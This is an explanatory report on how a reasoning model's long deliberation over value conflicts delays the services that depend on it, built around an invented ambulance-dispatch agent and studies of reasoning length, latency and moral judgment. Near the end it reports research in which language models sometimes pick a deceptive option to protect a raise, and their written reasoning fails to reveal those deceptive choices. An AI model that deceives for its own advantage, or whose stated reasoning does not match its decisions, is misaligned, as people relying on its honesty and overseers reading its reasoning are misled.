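# When an AI controller's long deliberation slows the services that depend on it

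## How an AI's thinking time becomes other people's waiting time

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The extra writing often improves the answer to a hard problem, but it takes time. In a chat, only the person who asked has to wait. When a reasoning model controls part of a larger operation, such as a power grid, a computer network or an emergency service, other people and programs wait too, and they may wait longest when the model has to balance conflicting goals. Research on this problem draws on recent work in machine learning and much older work in control engineering and queueing theory.

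In an invented example, an AI agent dispatches ambulances for a city. It handles one call at a time and receives one a minute on average. For a routine call, it reads the caller's details and the ambulances' positions, reasons for 400 tokens (fragments of text, often short words or pieces of longer ones) and names a crew. At 50 tokens a second, this takes 8 seconds. One call in twenty requires a choice between two patients. Only one ambulance is free; a man four streets away has chest pain, and a woman across town with a broken hip has already spent an hour on her kitchen floor. The agent goes back and forth between the urgency of the man's case and fairness to the woman, who has waited longer, for 12,000 tokens, which takes 240 seconds.

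The agent thinks for an average of 19.6 seconds per call, well under the minute between calls. But the hard calls, 5% of the total, account for 61% of the thinking time, and an average of four more people ring during each one. Working out how long those people wait requires a queue calculation, which comes later.

### Reasoning tokens and the delay they cause

A language model produces text one token at a time. An ordinary model starts on its answer at once, while a reasoning model first generates reasoning tokens, in which it breaks the problem down and tries out approaches. The user usually doesn't see these tokens. Researchers call the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training, "test-time compute". For a given model, the number of reasoning tokens is a convenient measure of how long it deliberates, meaning how long it reasons between receiving a case and acting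 on it. According to OpenAI's current developer guide, that number can be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands per problem, a range that includes both kinds of ambulance call.

The time from the arrival of a case to the decision is then a sum:

delay = waiting time + time to read the input + (tokens generated × seconds per token)

Waiting time covers any queue, whether for the agent's attention or for a free server. The other two terms, reading input and writing output, take very different amounts of time per token. A model can read its input tokens in parallel, but it has to generate output one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. With reasoning switched off, Epoch AI, a research institute, found that adding 10,000 tokens to a 100,000-token input delayed four OpenAI and Anthropic models by between 0.07 and 0.22 seconds. In 0.22 seconds the dispatcher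 could write eleven tokens. Reading causes a long delay only when the input is very large. By Epoch AI's fitted curves, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol began its reply after 1.3 seconds with 50,000 tokens of input and after 17.4 seconds with 850,000, so a dispatcher with months of call logs in its input would be delayed before it began to reason.

When the reasoning is long and the input is moderate, the last term is much larger than the others. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) ignore reading time and measure time by the number of generated tokens. At 0.02 seconds per token, the 12,000 tokens generated for the hard ambulance call take 240 seconds.

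Fifty tokens a second is a realistic speed for a large model. *GPT-6 Astra*, a profile by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists 45 to 49 tokens a second for the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm divides the tokens by the total time of the request, including the wait for the first token, so generation itself is somewhat faster. Even at 100 tokens a second, a dispatcher would need 120 seconds for the hard call.

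### Who decides how long the model thinks

Developers mostly choose an effort level rather than a number of tokens, and the model determines the number case by case. OpenAI has seven levels, from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of them. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five, from "low" to "max", and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Google's Gemini 2.5 models took a token budget, according to Google Cloud's documentation, but Gemini 3 takes a thinking level, which Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes as a relative guideline without a guaranteed token count. None of these settings guarantees a response time.

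Even at a fixed reasoning level, the amount of thought varies from one request to the next. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude models adjust whether and how much they reason based on the complexity of each request. OpenAI describes its models as adaptive too, using fewer tokens for simpler tasks. So the dispatcher can use 400 tokens on one call and 12,000 on the next, even if no one changes a setting.

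Developers cannot always switch reasoning off. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set effort to "none". Developers also cannot disable thinking on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, although either may skip it on a simple request. Prompting a model not to think is unreliable. In Anthropic's tests, the instruction "Answer directly without deliberating" did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Anthropic instead recommends lowering the effort level for routine turns, which some of its models allow in the middle of a conversation. This helps a dispatch centre only if it can separate routine calls from hard ones before the agent starts thinking about them.

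The level greatly affects the wait. The table gives the seconds until a model begins its answer, from Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic* and the firm's GPT-6 Astra profile. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI* states that this measure includes thinking time.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.1 | 9.7 | 22.5 | 50.9 | 244.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.9 | 13.0 | 19.5 | 57.6 | 333.7 |
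| GPT-6 Astra | 3.1 | 5.9 | 36.7 | 96.5 | 200.4 |

For comparison, Artificial Analysis found that the quickest OpenAI models with reasoning off, all of them small, begin to answer after 1.2 or 1.3 seconds. These figures are averages over a mixture of test tasks, and the table's columns differ by setting, so the table is not evidence about conflicts between values. It does make the invented numbers look ordinary, since eight seconds is a typical wait at low or medium effort and four minutes is typical at the maximum. Anthropic advises keeping "max" on Fable 5.2 for measuring the most the model can do and for rare tasks where time does not matter, since the gain over "xhigh" is often small.

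A developer also can't infer much about one provider's reasoning levels from another's. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put the same 100 moral scenarios to five models, each with a modest reasoning setting switched on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call, GPT-5.5 used 84, Gemini 3 Flash 532, DeepSeek-V3.1 912 and Qwen3.5 2,639. At the dispatcher's speed, the lowest average would take two thirds of a second and the highest 53 seconds. Newer models have since replaced several of these, and their figures will differ, but a dispatch centre that changed suppliers would still have to time the new model on its own calls before relying on any setting.

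### Controllers and the services that depend on them

In engineering, a controller is a system whose decisions direct a process or service. Here the controller is the dispatch agent. A dependent service either cannot proceed properly until the controller decides or shares the controller's computers. The ambulance crews are a dependent service, and so is the emergency department, which clears a bed once it knows who is coming.

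A deadline is the moment after which a decision loses some or all of its value. Some deadlines are sharp. An order for an ambulance to leave the motorway at the next exit is worthless once the ambulance has passed it. Other deadlines are gradual, as when a patient's chances fall a little with each minute.

If the controller has not decided by the deadline, a default action takes effect. The dispatch centre might set a rule that the free ambulance goes to the nearest patient, in this case the man with chest pain. If it sets no rule, the default is that the ambulance stays where it is and neither patient gets it. Wen and colleagues build defaults into the games on which they test language models. Their games move on at a fixed rate, whereas a conventional test pauses the game until the model has finished thinking. If no action is ready, the program supplies one. The snake in *Snake* keeps going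 in the same direction, and the cook in *Overcooked* stands idle. The snake's default is safe on an open board but fatal if there is a wall ahead, so how good a default is depends on the state of the world when it takes effect.

Long deliberation delays dependent services in two ways. Some services need the decision itself. The crew cannot leave without an address, and because the agent takes one call at a time, the next callers cannot get a crew until it has finished with the present one. Other services don't need the decision but run on the same hardware. Suppose the hospital has an assistant that drafts discharge letters on the same servers as the dispatcher. These servers process many requests at once, and each request occupies memory until its last token is generated. A 12,000-token deliberation occupies memory thirty times as long as a 400-token one. If enough long deliberations run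 at once, the letters have to queue for memory or are generated more slowly. This increases the waiting time or the seconds per token in their delay formula, even though the letters are no longer than before.

Epoch AI's measurements provide weak evidence of this second route. Epoch sent its requests one at a time, but the time to the first token still varied between requests of equal length. Its working hypothesis is that queueing and routing inside the providers' systems cause much of the variation. This hypothesis is based on observing commercial services from outside, and it does not identify other customers' long reasoning as the cause.

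The two routes need different remedies. More servers would speed up the assistant that writes the letters, but the crew would still wait just as long for its address, because one model has to generate 12,000 tokens in sequence first. A second dispatch agent could take the queued callers, but the two agents would then be assigning the same ambulances and would need a way to avoid sending one vehicle to two places.

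### From slow service to no service

A timeout, which limits how long a program waits for a response, can turn a late address into one that never reaches the ambulance crew. Suppose the tablets in the ambulances stop accepting a response after 60 seconds and show an error. Routine decisions take 8 seconds, well within the limit if the agent is free. Hard decisions take four minutes, so the agent keeps reasoning for 180 seconds after the timeout and produces an address that nobody receives. If the tablet then sends its request again, the agent may start the same deliberation from the beginning.

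A token cap on the model's side can have the same effect. OpenAI and Anthropic let developers set a hard limit on a request's total output, including reasoning. When an OpenAI model reaches the limit, the developer receives a response marked incomplete. This can happen before the model has produced any visible text, in which case the developer pays for the reasoning but gets no answer. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, the dispatcher would work on the hard call for 200 seconds and then stop without assigning an ambulance.

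It is difficult to choose a token cap that meets a deadline without cutting off hard calls. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting with its models. At 50 tokens a second, using that many would take more than eight minutes. A cap that guaranteed a decision within a minute would have to be 3,000 tokens or less, which would cut off every hard call. Anthropic suggests that developers whose responses are cut short either raise the cap or lower the effort. Its cap also applies to each request separately, so an agent that consults several tools before making one decision, such as a map and then a list of hospital beds, can use the full allowance at every step.

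To shorten the apparent wait, OpenAI also suggests having the model write a short preamble before it reasons in depth. An immediate reply may reassure a caller, but the ambulance crew still has no address. A monitoring system that timed only the first visible words would record a prompt response even though the crew was still waiting.

### The claims that need testing

The case for worrying about such a dispatcher assumes that conflict lengthens deliberation, that deliberation delays action, that delay harms dependent services, and that the harm can spread from them to others, but any of these claims can fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 reasoning tokens on Madur's moral scenarios, so a moral question does not by itself produce a long deliberation. Deliberation need not delay action if the ambulance can set off in a direction that suits both patients while the agent is still deciding between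 them. A four-minute delay may not harm a service with enough slack, and a jam at the dispatcher won't spread if crews and hospitals can manage without it for a while. Experiments on language models mostly address the first two claims. Most of the evidence for the last two comes from machinery, networks and software that had no language model in them, and how far it applies to an AI dispatcher has to be argued case by case.

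## Why conflicts between values take longer to decide

A value conflict is a choice in which no option is best by every value the agent must serve. The ambulance dispatcher faces one whenever urgency favours one patient and fairness favours another. Many value conflicts are easy to decide. If the man with chest pain had stopped breathing, the dispatcher would send him the crew at once, even though the woman with the broken hip had already waited an hour. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang describes a hard choice as one in which each option is better in some relevant respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. A dispatcher can face a hard choice for different reasons, and the reason affects what could end its deliberation.

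### Three kinds of hard choice

Suppose the dispatch centre rates urgency from 0 to 10 and gives the man 8 and the woman 3. It then adds one point for every twelve minutes a patient has waited. After an hour the woman's total is 3 + 5 = 8, the same as the man's, and a minute later she is ahead by a twelfth of a point. This is a near tie, a choice between options whose overall value is almost equal. The dispatcher knows what matters and how much, so the difficulty is in measurement. An error of one point in either urgency rating could reverse the result.

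Suppose nobody has told the dispatcher how much waiting should count. The woman's total is 5 if she gets one point per thirty minutes, which puts the man well ahead, but 13 if she gets one point per six minutes, which puts her well ahead. Either way the totals are far apart, so examining the patients more closely would not help. The dispatcher needs to know which value should weigh more, and only the people who set the centre's policy can tell it.

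There may also be no correct exchange rate between urgency and fairness. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both. A choice can still be easy without a common unit. No unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a person's well-being, but as Chang notes in *Hard Choices*, the achievement is clearly better. The dispatcher likewise needs no unit to put someone whose heart has stopped ahead of someone who has waited a long time. The choice is hard when the options also cannot be ranked, meaning the man's claim is neither stronger nor weaker than the woman's, nor equal to it. Some philosophers reserve "incommensurable" for this stronger condition.

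### The small-improvement test

We can test whether two options are equally good by improving one slightly and seeing whether it becomes better than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells a well-known example that the philosopher Joseph Raz gave in 1986. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

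Chang calls this the Small Improvement Argument. In its general form it concerns two options, A and B, and an improved version of the first, A+, and it compares all of them by the same standard:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, which contradicts the third line. So A and B are not equally good, and by the first line neither is better.

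The dispatcher can run the same test. Suppose the traffic clears, so that the crew would reach the woman two minutes sooner, and this adds half a point to her total. If the totals were tied at 8, she now has 8.5 and the tie is broken. If the dispatcher doesn't know the weight on waiting, her total is now either 5.5 or 13.5, so the dispatcher still can't tell whether it exceeds the man's 8. If the two claims can't be ranked, half a point probably won't change that. The improvement must be larger than the error in the ratings. In Chang's example, a diner can't choose between apple pie and lemon sorbet, and if one dollop of whipped cream makes too little difference to the pie, Chang adds a second.

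The test therefore identifies ties, but it cannot distinguish a dispatcher that lacks the right weight from one for which no right weight exists. Philosophers disagree about whether the second kind of case ever occurs. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sets out the rival views. One is that either one option is better or the two are equal, but people do not know which. Another is that "better than" is vague, like "bald", so it is neither true nor false that one option is better than the other. A third is that the options are incomparable. Chang's own view is that they are "on a par", meaning that they can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equal.

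Against the first view, Chang argues that the diner has all the relevant information, because only the diner is an authority on what tastes better to them at that moment. The dispatcher has no such authority over who ought to get an ambulance. Chang adds that a person can be certain enough for practical purposes without knowing everything, but accepts that higher stakes demand more confidence. The dispatcher's stakes are high, since a patient may die. So it is hard to rule out that a dispatcher who can't choose between two patients is simply missing a fact about the right policy.

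The disagreement affects when an agent may stop deliberating. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two standards for a justified choice. The stricter one requires an option at least as good as every alternative, and the looser one requires only that no alternative be better. If two options cannot be ranked, even as equals, an agent told to find the best one is looking for something that does not exist, while an agent told to avoid a worse one can stop as soon as it sees that neither is better. The wording of an instruction might therefore change how long a model thinks, though this is an inference from philosophy and not a measured effect.

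A known weakness of the looser standard is that it permits sending the ambulance to either the man or the woman, so an agent that reconsidered every few minutes could justifiably turn the ambulance round each time and reach neither. One reply in the philosophical literature is that if helping either patient is better than helping neither, the reasons for helping them are also reasons against switching.

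### Buridan's Principle

In *Buridan's Principle* (2012), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport gives a more general reason why some decisions take very long. Lamport argues that nothing physical can guarantee to make a discrete decision, such as left or right, within a fixed time if the decision depends on an input that varies continuously. The principle takes its name from the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan and from the story of an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport's version of the story is a short proof:

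1. Put one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1, and start the ass at a point *x* between them. Call its position after *t* seconds *A*ₜ(*x*).
2. An ass that is at a bale stays there, so *A*ₜ(0) = 0 and *A*ₜ(1) = 1 for every *t*.
3. Physical processes are continuous. For any given *t*, a small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in *A*ₜ(*x*).
4. A continuous function that runs from 0 to 1 takes every value in between. So some starting points, and in fact a whole range of them, leave the ass between the bales after *t* seconds.
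5. This is true for any *t*, including one long enough for the ass to starve.

The proof assumes nothing about how the ass decides, so it doesn't show how wide the fatal range is, which depends on the mechanism. Suppose the ass's distance from the midpoint doubles every second. If it starts 0.25 from the midpoint, it reaches a bale in one second. If it starts 0.0005 away, it needs about ten. If starting points are spread evenly along the line, half of all asses are still walking after one second, one in 1,024 after ten seconds, and about one in a million after twenty.

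Electronic circuits behave in much the same way. A computer regularly checks whether a device, such as a keyboard, has signalled for attention. If the signal is changing at the moment of the check, a wire that should carry 0 or 5 volts may carry 2.5, which some circuits will read as a 0 and others as a 1. Either answer will do, since the computer can deal with the keyboard now or one instruction later, but it has to settle on one. According to Lamport, the chance that a properly designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time, so engineers solve the problem by allowing slightly more of it. For example, the computer can decide whether to pause three instructions from now instead of immediately. Long delays are then rare but still possible. Lamport notes that a device that normally decides within a microsecond can be delayed for milliseconds by a test circuit built to find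 the undecided points.

Lamport's main example involving people is a railway crossing without a gate. A driver who reaches the stop sign long before the train arrives will cross ahead of it, and one who gets there after the train has arrived will wait for it to pass. The car's position when the train comes varies continuously with the driver's arrival time, so some times in between leave the car on the track. Because the track has width, there is a range of such times. The driver doesn't choose to be there, but starts to cross, hesitates, and goes back and forth between the brake and the accelerator. A gate reduces the risk but does not remove it, because it can come down on a hesitating car and slow it further. Lamport considers such accidents very unlikely but points out that nobody knows how unlikely, since investigators would not think to look for this cause.

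The problem remains even if a rule tells drivers to stop when they cannot decide, which is the way out people suggest most often. The driver still has to decide whether this is a case of being unable to decide, and that question has borderline cases too. Randomness, another suggestion, doesn't remove the problem either. Lamport agrees that tiny vibrations stop anyone from balancing a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but if the ball lands near the edge by chance, vibrations are as likely to keep it there as to make it fall.

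Choosing in advance works because it removes the decision. A driver who always waits for the train will not be hit by it. But Lamport objects that no driver will wait an hour for a train. A dispatch centre that always served the nearest patient would have the same trouble when that patient had only a grazed knee and someone further away was seriously ill. The centre would add an exception for much more serious cases further away, and some calls would then fall right at the edge of the exception.

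When it is safe to stop, a driver who sees a tree in the road can brake before reaching it and then take as long as they like to choose left or right. The dispatcher is more like the driver at the crossing, because its patients get worse while it decides.

### What a token cap guarantees

Buridan's Principle does not explain why a language model would think for four minutes. Lamport observes that the principle does not apply to most steps inside a computer because their inputs are not continuous. A stored bit has a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the machine never reads it while it is changing. A language model's input is a series of tokens from a fixed list, and the model computes each next token from them in a limited number of digital calculations. If two tokens score the same, a rule or a random draw picks one. The caller's voice and the ambulance's position vary continuously,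 but other equipment digitizes them first, and engineers have made long hesitations at that stage extremely rare.

The dispatcher's delay comes from the number of tokens the model generates. After each token, the model either continues reasoning or begins its answer, and without a cap, there is no guarantee that it will begin by any particular time. The practical similarity to Lamport's cases is that a system that normally decides quickly may occasionally take far longer. Experiments would have to test whether this happens mainly when the options are close.

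A token cap forces an output on time. It also avoids the problem with stopping when undecided, because a program can count to 3,000 without judging whether the model has reached a conclusion. But the model may still be deliberating when it reaches the cap. The dispatcher may have already chosen the man and be checking the street name, or it may be halfway through the argument for the woman. If the program then makes the model name a patient, the answer may depend on which argument happened to come last. If the program instead searches the unfinished text for an address, it could take the first one mentioned while the hospital's software takes the last. The two programs would then get different decisions from the same text, much as two circuits can read 2.5 volts as different values.

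### Close moral choices and human response times

Psychologists have long known that people take longer to choose between similar alternatives. In a note on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport recalls a psychology paper whose formula for decision time went to infinity as the two alternatives became equal. The data fitted the formula perfectly, but the author drew a curve with a finite peak and never mentioned the infinity.

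Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, found a similar pattern in moral choices. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks whom it should spare. One scenario sets three elderly people who are crossing against the signal against two adults and a child in the car. From each visitor's choices, Kim and colleagues estimated how much weight that person gave to features such as youth or being a doctor. They added up the weights for each outcome and took the difference, *U*, between swerving and staying on course. The predicted probability of swerving was then

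P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵁ)

The probability is 50% when *U* is 0 and 95% when *U* is 3. In 22,451 judgments by 1,727 people in the United States, responses were slower when the probability was closer to 50%.

These choices are true value conflicts, and the slow ones seem to be those where the person gives the two sides nearly equal weight. But a prediction of 50% can also mean that thirteen answers per person were too few for the model to predict the choice of someone who was not torn. Scenarios with more people also take longer to read, which could explain some of the delay. The study is good evidence that slow answers are associated with close moral choices, but weaker evidence that the closeness causes the delay.

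### Davidson's content-moderation experiment

*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) used a stronger design that set the difficulty in advance for both people and reasoning models. Davidson created 210,000 artificial social media posts that varied in which slur they contained, if any, and in topic, swearing, replies, number of likes, and the user's race and gender. Each of 1,854 American adults saw fifteen random pairs of posts and a hate-speech policy based on the platform X's, and picked the post in each pair more likely to break the policy. Six reasoning models then judged the same pairs. Davidson measured how long people took to make their first click and how many reasoning tokens the models used.

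The slurs fell into seven categories, which people in an earlier study had ranked by offensiveness, from no slur to racist slurs. A judge could decide quickly based on offensiveness when one post contained a racist slur and the other none, but needed another basis for deciding when both contained the same slur.

People took 31% longer when the two posts were equally offensive, and the models wrote between 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B) more reasoning. The differences were larger when pairs with no slurs were compared with the most lopsided pairs, in which only one post had a racist slur. People took 69% longer on the pairs with no slurs, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 109% more reasoning, and Qwen 3.5 9B wrote 1,009% more.

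The invented dispatcher used thirty times as many tokens on a hard call as on a routine one. Davidson's results support an increase, but not one that large. An increase of 306% would take a routine 400 tokens to about 1,600, or 32 seconds at the dispatcher's speed, which is less than the minute between calls. Eleven times as many tokens would take 89 seconds, which is more than a minute.

The shape of the results does resemble the dispatcher's. After adjustment for differences between individuals, the times people took had a single peak, but the token counts of five of the six models did not. Models' reasoning was mostly brief when the slurs were far apart in rank and long when they were the same or adjacent. For a service that waits on the model, few of the actual delays may therefore be close to the average.

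Summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning suggest where the extra length came from. Davidson and two assistants read 200 of them, half from pairs with the same slur. The posts' topic came up in 95% of the summaries for those pairs and 78% of the others, and replies and likes also came up more often for those pairs. This fits a familiar account of human choice, in which people decide by the most important attribute if they can and consider others only if it doesn't separate the options. A dispatcher that worked this way would settle most calls on urgency. For the rest, it would go on to consider waiting time, age, distance and the next free crew, and each would add tokens. The account is plausible but unproven, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its choice.

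A model's reasoning length correlated only weakly with human response time across single decisions, at 0.15 to 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the decisions by the combination of slurs in the two posts. The single-decision figures are lower partly because individual response times are noisy, since they include reading, distraction and moving the mouse. Together, the features Davidson varied explained just 6.6% of the variation in people's times, so even a perfect measure of their separate effects would have reached a correlation of only about 0.26 on single decisions. The high correlations disappeared when Davidson sorted the pairs into groups at random, so averaging alone did not produce them.

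If a dispatch centre's human dispatchers have always been slow with one category of call, a reasoning model may well be slow with it too. But the time they take on a particular call would be a poor guide to how long the model will take on that call.

### Reasoning length on other tasks

The same link appears on problems that have correct answers. MIT News reported in November 2025 that researchers at MIT's McGovern Institute had found that the kinds of problems that take reasoning models the most processing also take people time. Davidson gives their correlations within seven tasks, including arithmetic and formal logic, as 0.34 to 0.89. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) had 120 people choose the better of two explanations for everyday events, with 160 items in all. After allowing for item length, Arthur found correlations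 of 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models.

Arthur also ran some models repeatedly on the same items. Averaging over 25 runs with some randomness raised the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.41 to 0.55, and the figure took 19 runs to settle. The length of any one deliberation is partly chance, so a dispatcher could take noticeably different times over two identical calls.

Critics dispute what these correlations mean. Models might reason longer on hard problems because they learned to do so from longer worked examples in training, and some of the text may not help them reach an answer. These objections bear on whether models think like people, but they matter much less for delay, because tokens take the same time to generate whether or not they are useful.

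Lowering the effort setting may not remove the pattern either. Hu and Wang (2026) compared three effort levels on two open models in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* and found that reasoning length matched human response times equally well at each level. If this holds for a dispatcher, a lower setting would shorten its deliberations, but hard calls would still take longer than easy ones.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same problems. Models used more tokens when they got a problem wrong than when they got it right, while people spent less time on the ones they got wrong. People who are making no progress tend to move on, but a designer who replaces human dispatchers with a model can't assume that the model will do the same. The comparison doesn't settle whether the extra thought improves a choice between values.

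None of this research put a model in charge of anything. Davidson's models judged pairs of pictures with no deadline and nobody waiting for the result, and four of the six models dated from 2025. The comparisons were also mostly close on a single value, offensiveness, so the experiment is most informative about near ties. It did not vary how much one value should count against another or include options known to be impossible to rank. A simple, direct test for the dispatcher would give the model the same two patients many times, state the weight on waiting in only half of the runs, and compare the number of reasoning tokens.

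## Whether longer thought improves decisions about values

The ambulance dispatcher thinks for 232 seconds longer about a hard call than about a routine one. The dispatch centre can't mark the answers to see whether the extra time helps, as it could with sums, because nobody knows the correct choice between the man with chest pain and the woman on her kitchen floor. Researchers who study such choices therefore have to measure something other than correctness.

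Some studies measure whether several models agree after reasoning, since a shared verdict may mean they have found a good reason for it. Others measure whether a model's verdict stays the same when only an irrelevant detail changes, such as a patient's nationality. Researchers also test whether a model stays honest when honesty puts it at a disadvantage, and whether its actions fit the principles it states. An AI dispatcher could do well on any of these measures and still decide badly. One that always sent the crew to the younger patient would be consistent, and five models trained on similar text could all make the same mistake.

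### Agreement between models and with people

Madur measured how often five models reached the same verdict on 100 moral scenarios with reasoning off and on. Gemini 3 Flash has no true "off" setting, so Madur compared minimal with low reasoning for that model. Madur asked each question three times and took the majority answer as the verdict. Reasoning changed the verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The models also named the ethical theory behind each answer, and that label changed in 9% to 19% of scenarios. Reasoning therefore changed the justification more often than the choice, which is all an ambulance crew needs from the controller.

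The number of reasoning tokens, which varied eighty-fold between the models, does not explain these differences. The two models that used the most tokens also changed the most verdicts, but GPT-5.5 changed six times as many as Gemini 3 Flash with about a sixth of the tokens. The experiment compares each model fairly with itself, but it can't show the effect of a given amount of reasoning.

Without reasoning, all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. Many of the other 21 are cases that philosophers dispute too, such as torturing a suspect to find a ticking bomb. On those 21, the average number of pairs of models that agreed, out of ten possible pairs, rose from 5.4 to 6.7 with reasoning. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven.

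Reasoning also produced a lone dissenter on each of four scenarios where the models had been unanimous. Each dissenter disagrees with four other models, so these splits removed 16 agreeing pairs, while the disputed scenarios gained about 27. The net gain is about 11 pairs in a thousand, so agreement over all 100 scenarios hardly changed.

Even the gain on the disputed scenarios is uncertain. If reasoning made no difference, a rise this consistent would occur by chance about 2.6% of the time, but Madur made about twenty comparisons, and the result is not statistically significant after correcting for that. The 21 scenarios are also the ones on which the models happened to disagree the first time, so a second set of answers would probably show a little more agreement there even without reasoning.

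Agreement with people is harder to interpret. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave models a choice much like the dispatcher's. Two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has drunk heavily, used drugs, smoked or eaten badly. People and models rated this patient's responsibility for the habit almost identically, at 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, whereas the models usually chose to allocate it at random.

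Hosseini and colleagues ran seven of their twelve models both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, most model families judged responsibility more as people do, but their allocations moved, if anything, further towards a lottery. Whether that is an improvement depends on the disputed question of whether a patient's past habits should count. If the centre had decided in advance which cases should go to a lottery, a program could draw lots immediately. A dispatcher that reasoned for four minutes before drawing lots would make both patients wait for a result they could have had at once.

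### Consistency when irrelevant details change

Ten of Madur's scenarios appeared in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's race, religion or occupation. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 on two each. With reasoning, all three models were inconsistent on only one. Claude and Gemini were inconsistent on one with or without reasoning. This is encouraging, but the total improvement is only four cases. Ten other scenarios appeared in two wordings, and Claude and DeepSeek were each inconsistent on one more of these with reasoning than without.

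Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, ran a much larger test, though on business decisions and not moral ones. Seven models answered 30 questions, each in two versions that differed only in something that ought not to matter. In the anchoring questions, for example, one version mentioned a number that had no bearing on the estimate. Kraishan asked each version ten times at each setting, for 12,350 calls in all, and scored the shift between versions as

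*s* = *k* × (average answer with the irrelevant feature − average answer without it) / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of points on the answer scale, and *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the answers shifted the way people's typically do. If the average answer on an 11-point scale moves two points in that direction, the score is 0.2.

Reasoning models shifted 0.031 more than comparable models without reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. No model's shifts shrank reliably as it reasoned for longer. Anchoring averaged 0.163, or about 1.6 points on an 11-point scale, and was as strong with the longest reasoning as with none. Telling models to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions that tested it, by an average of 0.015, but five questions are too few to rule out chance.

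The token limits controlled the models' thinking only loosely. When Kraishan raised the limit from 1,024 to 8,192, Claude Haiku 4.5's average use rose from 437 tokens to 620, while GPT-5.1's stayed at 116 to 118. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 reasoning model often exceeded the lower limit. Asking for a length in the prompt seems to work no better. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024. Because the limits were loose, Kraishan compared bias with the tokens the models actually used. The averages for single questions never exceeded about 3,400, so the experiment doesn't show whether a dispatcher gains anything between 3,400 tokens and 12,000.

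### Honesty and stated values

The clearest evidence that longer reasoning can help comes from *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026). In one of its dilemmas, a manager praises an employee for a teammate's analysis, and telling the truth means losing a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. Six open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families chose an option either immediately or after writing 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues then measured the probability that the model gave to the honest option.

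Without reasoning, the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often the more they stood to lose by it. Reasoning made the honest choice more likely in every model family, and in general, the more sentences a model wrote, the more honest it became. People seem to show the opposite pattern, since earlier experiments found them more honest under time pressure. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, but the results were almost the same at low, medium and high thinking levels.

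The models' arguments may not explain their decisions. Yuan and colleagues had another model read Gemma 3 27B's reasoning, cut off just before it revealed the decision, and predict the outcome. Its predictions were right for 97% of the cases that ended in honesty but only 53% of those that ended in deception, which is close to chance. Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. Rewording the question or sampling a second answer also turned deception into honesty more often than the reverse, so reasoning may act partly by disturbing the answer in a similar way.

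They also found that when reasoning changed the choice, the models reached their final position long before they stopped writing. If the dispatcher behaves the same way, the last part of its four minutes delays the ambulance without affecting where it goes.

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) got a less favourable result with a different measure. They wrote 4,941 requests for advice and asked each model whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, including security, tradition and achievement. The model then answered the request twice, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning. A pair of language models labelled the values in each reply, and the researchers scored how well these labels matched the values the answering model had stated. A perfect match scores 1, and random labels score about 0.3.

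| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
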